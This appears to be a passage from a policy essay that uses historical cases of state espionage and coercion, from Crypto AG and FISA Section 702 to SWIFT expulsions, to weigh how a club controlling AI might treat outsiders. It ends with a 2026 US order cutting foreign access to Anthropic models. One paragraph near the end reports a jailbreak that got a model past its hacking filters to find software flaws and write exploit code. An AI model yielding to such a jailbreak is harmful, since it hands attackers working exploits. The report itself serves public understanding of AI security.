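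Australian governments long refused to confirm or deny the bugging, and what the Australians heard is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed the terms. Timor-Leste's share rose from 18% to 50% while Australia was presumably listening to its ministers, so the operation did not prevent a large improvement. But a boundary halfway between the two coasts might have given Timor-Leste most of the field, and it would have been useful to Australia to know how long a cabinet short of money was willing to wait for one.

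Timor-Leste learned of the bugging from a former Australian intelligence officer, known publicly as Witness K, and in 2013 it asked an arbitration tribunal to declare the treaty invalid. HSF Kramer's *ICJ orders provisional measures in proceedings between East Timor and Australia* (2014), a law firm's note, values the treaty at $40 billion and says Timor-Leste claimed that Australia had failed to negotiate in good faith. On 3 December 2013 Australian security officers raided the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste and took documents, including its correspondence about the arbitration.

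Timor-Leste went to the ICJ over the raid, since the court had no case before it about the bugging itself. In March 2014 the judges ordered Australia to keep the papers sealed and make sure that nobody used them to Timor-Leste's disadvantage, by 12 votes to 4. By 15 votes to 1 they told it not to interfere in communications between Timor-Leste and its lawyers over the arbitration or future talks on the boundary. The summary of the order, in the International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), sets out the reasoning:

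1. The UN Charter makes states equal in sovereignty.
2. When two states try to settle a dispute peacefully, that equality has to hold between them.
3. A state in arbitration or negotiation can therefore expect to prepare and conduct its case without interference from the other side.
4. So it plausibly has a right to confidential dealings with its legal advisers.

At this stage the judges had to find only that the right was plausible. Australia's attorney-general had promised to keep the papers from anyone involved in the dispute, but he allowed their use for national security, and the judges thought that left a risk of disclosure. They refused Timor-Leste's request to have the papers handed to the court. Australia returned the papers in 2015 and Timor-Leste dropped the case, so the judges never reached a final ruling.

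If the reasoning is right, it seems to protect the cabinet room where ministers decide their position as well as a lawyer's files. Spying on a negotiating partner would then be unlawful, though ordinary spying may not be. In that case, the defenders' claim that states tolerate espionage would not cover the kind of spying that outsiders have most reason to fear from an AI club.

In 2016 Timor-Leste used a procedure in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that required Australia to attend talks before a panel of conciliators, which could not impose a result. The two governments ended the 2006 treaty the next year. In 2018 they signed a new one that set a permanent boundary and gave Timor-Leste 70% or 80% of the Greater Sunrise revenue, depending on where the pipeline ran.

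The difference between 50% and 70–80% does not measure what the bugging cost Timor-Leste, because by 2018 the scandal had embarrassed Australia, and Australia wanted to be seen to respect the law of the sea while other countries were quarrelling with China over it. The order of events suggests that Australia's withdrawal from the court mattered at least as much as the bugging. The withdrawal took away Timor-Leste's best alternative to signing, and the terms improved once the country had another way to bring Australia before a third party. The withdrawal was lawful and came with no explicit threat, but it put some of the same pressure on Timor-Leste that coercion would have.

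Critics have a strong case here. Australia, a rich state, spied on a much poorer one for money, in circumstances that Lubin classes as abusive, and then prosecuted Witness K and the lawyer Bernard Collaery for revealing it. A court gave Witness K a suspended sentence in 2021, and a new government dropped the charges against Collaery in 2022. Defenders can point out that Australia never threatened force and that Timor-Leste eventually got a better treaty. Exposure of the spying made that treaty easier to get, and it happened because one officer acted on conscience.

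### Crypto AG

Unlike the other cases, which each concern one set of talks, Crypto AG gave its owners access to the communications of dozens of governments at once, for decades. In the 1950s its founder, Boris Hagelin, informally agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to restrict sales of the firm's best cipher machines. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the firm outright for $5.75 million.

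The machines produced messages that looked thoroughly scrambled but had weaknesses that American and German codebreakers could exploit. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), which draws on leaked CIA and BND histories, describes how the designers tried to hide the flaw from ordinary statistical tests and make it look like a mistake to anyone who found it. Two engineers at the firm concluded they could break one model by comparing only 100 characters of scrambled text with the original. In 1977 the chief executive fired another engineer after the NSA complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syria's messages. The engineer had apparently fixed the Syrian machines.

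At times in the 1980s, Crypto machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Soviet Union and China never bought them, so the operation mostly exposed weaker states. Dover and Aldrich, in *Cryptography and the Global South*, estimate that countries like the United States read about half of all secret traffic across the Global South in the 1970s and 1980s. The two agencies spent the profits from selling the machines on other operations.

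The source for much of this is unusually good, though it has limits. In *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee (GPDel) judged the CIA history authentic but found errors in its account of Switzerland. Miller notes that the two histories contain little about how anyone used the intelligence. Dover and Aldrich believe the intelligence significantly affected economic and political negotiations, but they cannot yet show what effect individual intercepts had. Their claim is plausible, since governments rarely spend decades reading messages they find useless, but it remains mostly an inference.

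The clearest link to a negotiation is Camp David in 1978, where President Carter hosted the leaders of Egypt and Israel. *The intelligence coup of the century*, Miller's article as reprinted in The News International, reports that the NSA was secretly monitoring President Anwar Sadat's messages to Cairo. Egypt recovered the Sinai peninsula and made peace with Israel, but the talks left the future of the Palestinians vague. A mediator who knows one side's limits can use them to find terms that side will accept, or to press it towards the other side's terms. No public document shows which Carter did. The leaked files list Israel among at least four countries that knew of the operation or received intelligence from it. That does not prove that Israel saw Sadat's messages, but Egyptians could reasonably wonder whether it did.

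Intercepts helped much less where the United States had little to bargain with. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, it followed the communications of Iran's leaders, and Algeria, the mediator, was also a Crypto customer. Iran still held the Americans for 444 days. During the Falklands War in 1982, the United States gave Britain intelligence from Argentina's Crypto traffic, but the CIA history does not record what kind, so how much it helped is unknown.

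Libya is the case in which reading messages led most directly to force. In April 1986 a bomb in a West Berlin disco killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman, and ten days later American aircraft bombed Libya. President Reagan told the public that Libya's embassy in East Berlin had received orders for the attack and reported its success, which made it obvious that the Americans had read its messages. Relations were already hostile and Reagan might have struck without the intercepts, but they gave him evidence he could present as irrefutable. Defenders could argue that good evidence makes a government less likely to bomb the wrong country. Critics see the episode as a rare documented example of the step from listening to attacking, which they expect an AI club to take.

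The CIA also used the machines to follow the assassination campaigns of South American dictators. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that collects declassified documents, the agency used them to listen as generals plotted coups in countries such as Chile and Argentina. This gave the agency an advantage over the plotters, but the histories mostly leave out what it did with the knowledge.

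Crypto AG, then, gives little support to either side of the argument over bargaining and coercion, because the record of what its owners gained is so thin. It is better evidence of how a small group of states behaves when its members share a secret advantage, which matters because some plans for AI clubs rely on members to restrain one another. West German officers were often aghast at how readily the Americans spied on allies, including Italy and Greece, and the 2013 disclosures showed that the habit had lasted. Dobson (2020) finds in *Operation Rubicon* that German intelligence chiefs repeatedly expressed moral qualms but went ahead anyway.

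Switzerland did not restrain the operation either. Its foreign intelligence service learned in 1993 who owned the firm and set out to get the technical details it needed to break the machines' encryption itself, later with American consent. The service did not tell the ministers responsible for it, and the defence minister first heard of the operation in 2019. Reunified Germany did leave in 1993, because the BND thought the risk of exposure had become too great. The CIA bought Germany's share and kept the firm running until 2018.

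## What has held spying states back

West German intelligence gave up its share of Crypto AG because it feared exposure, not because its officers had qualms about reading allies' messages. The motive matters for predicting an AI club's conduct, because a government that holds back out of fear may stop holding back once it has less to fear.

People usually give four reasons why states with a spying advantage held back. Rivals could spy on them in return. Using a secret could reveal its source. Agencies needed people to listen, translate and analyse. And courts, legislatures and leaks made abuse risky. These reasons predict different behaviour. If the threat of retaliation mattered most, a state would spy less on countries that could spy back. If courts mattered most, it would behave best towards the people those courts protect.

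### Rivals could spy back

During the Cold War the two countries best able to spy on each other did so constantly. Soviet agents hid a microphone in a wooden carving that hung in the American ambassador's Moscow residence until 1952. In the 1970s American divers attached a recorder to a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk. Rovner points out that small states have also spied on large ones for centuries. The understanding between American and Soviet officers about each other's families protected the officers but did not limit how much either side could collect.

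The end of the Cold War is a better test. If the Soviet Union's ability to spy back had been restraining the United States, American spying should have surged after 1991. Instead, the NSA lost about a third of its staff during the 1990s, according to Michael Hayden, who became its director in 1999. It grew again after the attacks of September 2001. The agency's size followed what the government wanted to know rather than what rivals could do in return.

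Rovner (2021), in *Why Restraint in the Real World Encourages Digital Espionage*, thinks a sensible state spies less when it has an overwhelming lead, because it can see that it is ahead without stealing anything. Secrets become more valuable as the gap narrows. By that reasoning, a club far ahead of everyone else would have less need to spy on most outsiders. But the United States kept spying on weaker countries during the NSA's lean years, when the CIA continued to run Crypto AG.

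Rovner does advise caution about spying on nuclear command networks. In a deep crisis, a state that finds intruders in its network may be unable to tell spying from an attempt to disable its weapons, and it may act on the worse assumption. That is a strong reason to leave such networks alone, but it depends on the victim's nuclear weapons rather than its spies, so it doesn't protect countries without nuclear weapons.

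### Using a secret can cost the source

In May 1927 British ministers read Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament, deciphered by British codebreakers, to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union switched to the one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break if its users never repeat a key, and Britain lost its best source on Soviet policy.

A government that learns from such mistakes will compare what it gains by using a secret with what it may lose. Suppose a source is worth 10 units a year and should last another eight years. If using it openly carries a 50% chance of losing it, the expected loss is 40 units, so the use must be worth more than that. This restraint fails when a government has little to lose, either because it can easily replace the source or because it expects a war next month and cares little about the following eight years.

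A government can also invent another explanation for what it knows. In January 1917 British codebreakers read a telegram in which Arthur Zimmermann, the German foreign minister, offered Mexico American territory in return for an alliance. Publishing it would have revealed that Britain had broken German codes and was reading messages sent over an American diplomatic cable. British agents therefore obtained another copy in Mexico City and gave that version to Washington. Protecting the source delayed the use of the telegram by about five weeks. The United States entered the war in April. In the Second World War, when Allied commanders learned of a convoy from deciphered messages, they often sent an aircraft to be seen above it before they attacked.

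When President Reagan revealed in 1986 that the United States had read Libya's messages, he put Crypto AG at risk, because Iran used the same machines. Iran did not act on its suspicions until 1992, when it arrested one of the firm's salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. The arrest was one reason the Germans became afraid. The danger of losing a source is real, but it mostly discourages governments from using intelligence publicly. It hardly protects a government whose opponent reads its instructions and keeps quiet about it, as Hughes did with Japan's in 1921.

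### Too few people to listen

Close surveillance took a large workforce when people had to do it. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 inhabitants, as well as perhaps 180,000 informers. A dictatorship could do this at home, but no state could watch the rest of the world in the same way.

Agencies that listened abroad collected far more than they could read. American codebreakers worked on wartime Soviet telegrams from 1943 to 1980 and read parts of about 3,000. On 10 September 2001 the NSA intercepted two messages in Arabic, one of which said that the next day was "zero hour". Its linguists translated them on 12 September. This limit protected countries that mattered little to Washington, because an agency short of linguists spends their time elsewhere. Software that can translate and summarise would loosen this restraint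 more directly than any other.

Agencies also relied on people who could object. In 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, leaked an American request for help in spying on members of the UN Security Council before the vote on Iraq. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials and the FBI director were ready to resign over part of STELLARWIND, an NSA surveillance programme, and President Bush changed it. But such cases are rare. Thousands of people worked on the NSA's programmes in the twelve years before Snowden's leaks. Gun's leak also did not stop the invasion of Iraq.

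### American surveillance before outside checks

The United States is the best place to test the last explanation, because the same agencies worked with almost no outside checks until the 1970s and with several afterwards. Most of what the public knows about the earlier period comes from a Senate committee that Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, led in 1975 and 1976. It could demand documents and testimony, and it found that:

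- FBI headquarters had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and had opened 65,000 of them in 1972 alone
- the CIA had opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973
- the NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams from three American companies between 1947 and 1975
- the CIA had indexed about 300,000 names while looking for foreign influence on protesters

The FBI's treatment of Martin Luther King was the worst case. In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved taps on the phones at King's home and offices, after the FBI alleged that one of his advisers was a communist. The FBI then hid microphones in King's hotel rooms. In November 1964, shortly before he was to receive the Nobel Peace Prize, it mailed him recordings from those rooms with an anonymous letter, which he understood as an invitation to kill himself. Officials also offered damaging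 material to journalists and tried to keep universities from giving him honorary degrees and the pope from meeting him. The Senate's Church Committee concluded that the FBI aimed to destroy him as a leader of the civil rights movement.

Judged by its purpose, this began as intelligence collection and became covert action against an American citizen. William Sullivan, who had run the FBI's domestic intelligence division, told the committee that the bureau had used the same methods at home that it used against Soviet agents. "We did not differentiate," he said. For critics of AI clubs, this is a very clear example of a capability spreading from use against a dangerous enemy to use against a peaceful one.

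At first, fear of publicity held these programmes back, and most ended before any court or legislature ordered them to stop. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, stopped its mail opening in 1966 because he feared exposure. He closed its programme of secret harassment in April 1971, weeks after burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies to newspapers. The NSA stopped collecting the telegrams in May 1975, when Church's investigators were already asking about them.

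Congress then made the limits more durable with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created a secret court. Agencies that wanted to listen to someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes generally had to persuade the court that the target was a foreign power or its agent. The act did little to protect foreigners abroad.

### The record under Section 702

After the Bush administration had gone around the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), Congress changed it in 2008. Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of non-Americans it reasonably believes to be abroad from American companies, without a separate court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit rules to the FISA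 court each year for choosing targets and for handling and searching what the agencies collect. If the court approves the rules, the government can order companies to help with the collection.

The same databases hold messages that Americans send to targets, and the FBI can search them for an American's name or email address without a warrant. According to *FBI Section 702 query violations*, an encyclopaedia article, FBI staff made more than 278,000 searches between 2020 and early 2022 that did not meet the legal standard. They searched for Black Lives Matter protesters, people who attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, donors to a congressional campaign, journalists, members of Congress and victims of crime. The court called the violations "persistent and widespread".

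House Intelligence Committee Democrats, who support the law, acknowledge the FBI's "poor record of compliance" in a fact sheet but argue that Congress addressed it with more than 50 reforms in 2024. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice who testified to Congress in January, says the FBI failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

The table gives the number of FBI searches for Americans, proper and improper, from *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government fact sheet. It also gives the number of foreign targets that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counted in the same years, most recently in its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

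| Year | FBI searches for Americans | Foreign targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 246,073 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | 268,590 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 291,824 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 349,823 |

Searches for Americans fell by 94% in three years. They rose by 34% in 2025, an increase ODNI calls slight. Much of the fall came before the 2024 reforms, after the court had criticised the FBI and while the bureau was tightening its procedures. Congress had also written Section 702 to expire every few years unless renewed, so the agencies had good reason to show improvement each time they sought renewal.

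The comparison with the 1960s suggests that outside checks help. The public record of Section 702 contains many searches that the FBI had no right to make, but nothing like the campaign against King. Hoover's death in 1972 and changing attitudes to protest may explain some of the improvement. The recent record may also be less complete, because Congress has not investigated the agencies as thoroughly since the Church Committee. Still, searches fell soon after the court and Congress applied pressure, so that pressure probably explains a good part of the fall.

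### The checks in late 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to agree on a renewal. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, attributes this partly to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a loyal housing official, as temporary head of ODNI, which lost the law much of its Democratic support. But the agencies went on collecting, because the surveillance court had approved a year of collection in March and the law lets them use that approval until it expires on 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service expects the government to need a separate court order for most targets after that. In June, two Republican committee chairmen asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

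Intelligence officials want FISA Section 702 restored. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to add a renewal to the annual defence bill (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026).

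The main dispute is whether the FBI should need a warrant to search surveillance data for information about Americans. *Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that it should not, because a government may read what it already lawfully holds, and notes that the surveillance court has agreed four times. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes the first court decision to disagree, issued by a federal district court in 2025. The case is now before a federal appeals court for the second time.

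The public cannot easily judge how well the rules now work. In June, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a campaign group, said that a recent surveillance court ruling had found significant compliance problems. The court's March 2026 decision was still secret in late November, when EPIC sued to obtain it (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*).

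The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member watchdog that reviews counterterrorism programmes, has fared worse. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member and no quorum, according to Midpage's case summary, *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). Two of them sued, and in May District Judge Reggie Walton ruled in their favour. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* quotes his warning that an unlimited power to fire would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee". In July the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his ruling while it considered the case.

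Then, at the end of June 2026, the Supreme Court decided that presidents may freely fire members of independent agencies (Law360, *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*). James (2026) was still defending the board in November, in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. But if the president can dismiss its members at will, the board is no longer an outside check on him, even with all five seats filled.

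### What foreigners gained

Most of these checks protect Americans. In the table's foreign column, ODNI counted about 89,000 foreign targets in 2013, the year of Snowden's disclosures, and nearly four times as many in 2025. The 2024 law that tightened the rules on searches for Americans also widened the definition of foreign intelligence to cover the international drug trade, and the court approved collection for that purpose in April 2025. Even a warrant rule would not protect foreigners, because it would apply only to searches for Americans.

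Foreigners gained more from European courts. In 2015 and 2020, the European Union's Court of Justice struck down arrangements under which companies moved Europeans' personal data to the United States. Both cases began with complaints by Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner. In 2020 the judges held that Section 702 went further than necessary and that Europeans had no proper court to challenge it in. American companies depend on Europeans' data, so the US government had to respond.

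In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order, numbered 14086, that gave foreigners several protections:

- Agencies may collect communications only for listed purposes, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate.
- They may not collect them to suppress dissent, or to give American companies a commercial advantage.
- People from approved countries can complain to an official at ODNI and then to a new Data Protection Review Court inside the Justice Department.

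Complainants never learn whether anybody spied on them, because they get the same reply whether the court found no violation or found one and had it corrected. A president can also revoke the order without Congress.

The European Commission accepted these protections in July 2023 and allowed the data to flow again under a new framework. In September 2025 the EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the framework by Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament. He appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier arrangements. In April 2026 ODNI still described foreigners as having privacy protections, but those protections rest partly on the weakened privacy board. Tech Policy Press' *Watching the Watchers* (2025) notes that the Commission relies on the board's reports to judge American practice. In a letter to Congress, the Brennan Center (2025) and other groups warned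 that weakening the board made the framework more likely to fail in European courts. The General Court did not settle that point, because it judged the framework on the facts of 2023.

The limits on collection apply to foreigners everywhere, but the right to complain covers only the EU and a few countries close to it. Britons and the Swiss can use it, for example, but Brazilians and Kenyans cannot. This fits the critics' expectation that a powerful state restrains itself towards those who can retaliate.

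German judges gave foreigners more protection without any such bargaining. In May 2020, in a case brought mostly by foreign journalists, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the BND must respect the basic rights of foreigners living abroad, and parliament created a new independent body to supervise the agency. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights likewise let two people outside Britain challenge British interception. Courts can therefore protect outsiders on principle, though so far they have done so in countries that spy much less than the United States.

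### The atomic monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Unlike a spy agency's secrets, the bomb gave its holder force directly, so this case is a good test of whether states abuse exclusive power when they don't need anyone's cooperation. The restraint that needs explaining came after the United States began its monopoly by destroying Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing well over 100,000 people in a country that had no atomic bombs to use in return.

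Historians have found no record of an explicit American nuclear threat against the Soviet Union. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum in 1946 to get Soviet troops out of Iran, but nobody has found it. Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but he found their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, more stubborn than before. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, Truman sent 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. They were the type that had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs.

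Washington gained little from it. Stalin kept up the Berlin blockade for another ten months, until an airlift defeated it. The communists also completed their takeovers of Hungary and Czechoslovakia during the American nuclear monopoly. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), concludes from Soviet sources that the American bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but also less willing to compromise, for fear of looking weak.

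Statistical work supports the view that nuclear weapons are poor tools of coercion. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. Threats from nuclear states succeeded about 20% of the time, and threats from other states about 32%. Matthew Kroenig's findings are more hawkish. In crises between nuclear states, the side with more warheads won over three times as often, but his data don't cover crises in which only one side had nuclear weapons. Nuclear states may also take on harder disputes, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the weapons.

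The simplest explanation for Truman's restraint is that he had few atomic bombs. The United States had 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that none were kept assembled, that a team needed about two days to assemble one, and that only some 30 aircraft could carry them in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

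The bomb's effects also seem to have horrified Truman. In July 1948 he told his advisers that it "isn't a military weapon" and that it killed women and children. Nina Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), traces how such feelings became a norm against nuclear use over the following decades. The norm had barely begun to form in the 1940s, so it can explain only part of what happened then.

The treatment of allies is less reassuring. Britain had helped to build the bomb, and in the Quebec Agreement of 1943 Britain and the United States promised not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. In 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut off nearly all sharing of nuclear information, including with Britain. Two years later Britain gave up its right of consent in return for limited cooperation. A partner in an AI club could likewise lose its veto once it is no longer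 needed.

In June 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international authority. It would have given up its bombs only after controls were working, and no permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union, which was building its own bomb, refused. Klaus Fuchs and other spies helped it test one in August 1949, sooner than it otherwise could have, which ended the American monopoly.

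### Norms and limits

Two of the four explanations describe limits on capability. An agency held back by a shortage of linguists, or by the risk of losing a source if it uses it, is not showing good will and can be expected to do more as soon as it can. The threat of being spied on in return is a weak limit, and the few real norms it produced protected spies rather than their targets. Norms matter most in outside checks, because judges, legislators and leakers act on ideas about what a government may do, but those norms have mostly covered a country's own citizens.

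A norm's strength is easiest to judge when other limits on the same behavior are gone. The American arsenal passed 1,000 bombs in 1953, when the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many and few means of reaching American cities. Marc Trachtenberg has shown that officials seriously discussed starting a war while the United States was still ahead. Neither Truman nor Eisenhower started one, which suggests that more than a shortage of bombs had been holding presidents back, although Soviet forces could still have devastated Western Europe.

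The ban on assassination has been less effective. After Church's committee revealed CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, President Ford prohibited political assassination in 1976, and every president since has kept the ban. Armed drones later made it much easier to kill a chosen person abroad. Government lawyers decided that killing someone in self-defence was not assassination, and in January 2020 the United States killed Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most senior generals, while the ban was still in force.

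## Control of access as a means of pressure

A spy agency can learn what another country's bankers are doing but usually can't stop them, whereas a state that controls something the bankers need can. An AI club might be able both to watch outsiders who used its models and to cut them off. Farrell and Newman's theory of network hubs allows for both, but it leaves open whether a state that watches a network will go on to cut others off from it. The longest record of both comes from SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions. The nearest evidence from AI covers only 18 days in June 2026, when the US government barred foreigners from two American models.

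### SWIFT: from reading messages to expelling banks

SWIFT is a cooperative owned by its member banks, with headquarters near Brussels. It holds no money, but a bank without it has to send payment instructions abroad by slower and less trusted means. In 2001 SWIFT kept a copy of its messages at a data centre in Virginia. Weeks after the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury began ordering it to hand over messages from that centre, and searched them for payments by suspected terrorists. The orders rested on a 1977 law that gives the president economic powers in an emergency, so the Treasury did not need approval from a judge or a foreign government. The public did not know about the orders, though a few central banks did.

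In June 2006 American newspapers revealed the programme, and Belgium's privacy regulator found that SWIFT had broken European law. SWIFT opened a new centre in Switzerland and, from the end of 2009, stopped copying messages between European banks to Virginia, so the Treasury had to ask for them. In February 2010 the European Parliament rejected a first agreement by 378 votes to 196. It approved another in July, after the United States agreed that the Treasury would search only for links to terrorism, that Europol (the EU's police agency) would check each request, and that an EU official would monitor the searches in Washington. Europe obtained this outside check by regaining physical control of the data.

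SWIFT would not expel banks without an order from European authorities, so a subpoena was not enough to cut them off. In February 2012 a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT if it went on serving Iranian banks. European governments had their own reasons to agree. They feared Iran's nuclear programme, the UN Security Council had already imposed sanctions over it, and the EU had just adopted an embargo on Iranian oil. On 15 March the EU prohibited SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and two days later SWIFT disconnected about 30 of them. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its nuclear work, and most of the banks returned early the next year. This was full coercion, since Iran faced a demand and made a concession, although losing oil sales probably hurt it more than losing SWIFT.

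The next time, the United States acted without the EU's support. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which the EU wanted to keep, and renewed American sanctions. The EU prohibited European companies from obeying them, but SWIFT suspended Iranian banks that November after American officials warned that it could face sanctions too. European governments set up a company called INSTEX to trade with Iran by other means, but it completed only one transaction and closed in 2023.

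Europeans decided how far to cut Russia off from SWIFT. Britain proposed expelling Russian banks in 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, but the EU did not act. When Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, the EU cut off seven banks. It spared Gazprombank, and for some months Sberbank, because European customers were still paying for Russian energy through them. Russia did not withdraw, and it had been building its own messaging system since 2014.

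The US Treasury began reading SWIFT messages eleven years before the first large cut-off, and from 2004 the same Treasury office ran both the tracking programme and a campaign to persuade foreign banks to drop Iran. Still, nothing public shows that messages collected to find terrorists helped to choose the Iranian banks, and the EU could have expelled those banks even if the Treasury had never read a message. Expelling a bank can also weaken surveillance, since the bank moves its messages to channels that the Treasury may not be able to read. Critics have a stronger argument in the change between 2012 and 2018. The first expulsion of Iranian banks required a coalition, but six years later Washington got the same result against its allies' wishes.

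### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut foreigners off from two AI models without needing a coalition. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable was for general use and had filters to block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer filters, and only vetted organisations could use it, to find and repair flaws in important software. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to stop any foreign national from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

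The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the order ended, traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic repeated the tests on other models. Several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

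Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government took the jailbreak much more seriously. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein relays the account of David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Other explanations circulated. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions an unconfirmed worry that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the flaw. Froman, in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, adds a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission.

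Rozenshtein thinks the department relied on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement by letter, with immediate effect. The department had used such letters to stop chip sales to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The rules fit awkwardly, because Fable ran on servers that Anthropic controlled and foreign customers never received a copy. Tech Policy Press notes that customers in such cases gain access to a capability across the border rather than possession of a technology. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill extending export law to remote use, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law did not cover it.

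Domestic law therefore restrained the government less than it had with the internet. The department used doubtful legal means, and Anthropic complied the same day while disagreeing publicly. A court might eventually have ruled against the order, but foreign customers would have lost the service in the meantime.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 organisations, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the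 controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and advance copies of its threat reports. It already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Some of the malicious activity it reports will presumably involve foreign users, so the government will learn more about them. Here the threat of a cut-off came first and led to the government getting more information, whereas the Treasury read SWIFT messages years before anyone expelled a bank.

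### What the NSA does with the model

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that an order aimed at foreigners also cut off some National Security Agency analysts from the model, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements. The agency's red teams, who attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had used Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for vetted organisations. Senator Mark Warner had said that month that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. An American official later said that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of a red-team test of the agency's security.

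The NSA has also worked on using Mythos against other countries. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using the model although the Pentagon, its parent department, had blacklisted Anthropic. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, the agency began with its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, and then explored offensive operations. In June the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help with this. Sources cited in Paganini's *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026) said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set the model up.

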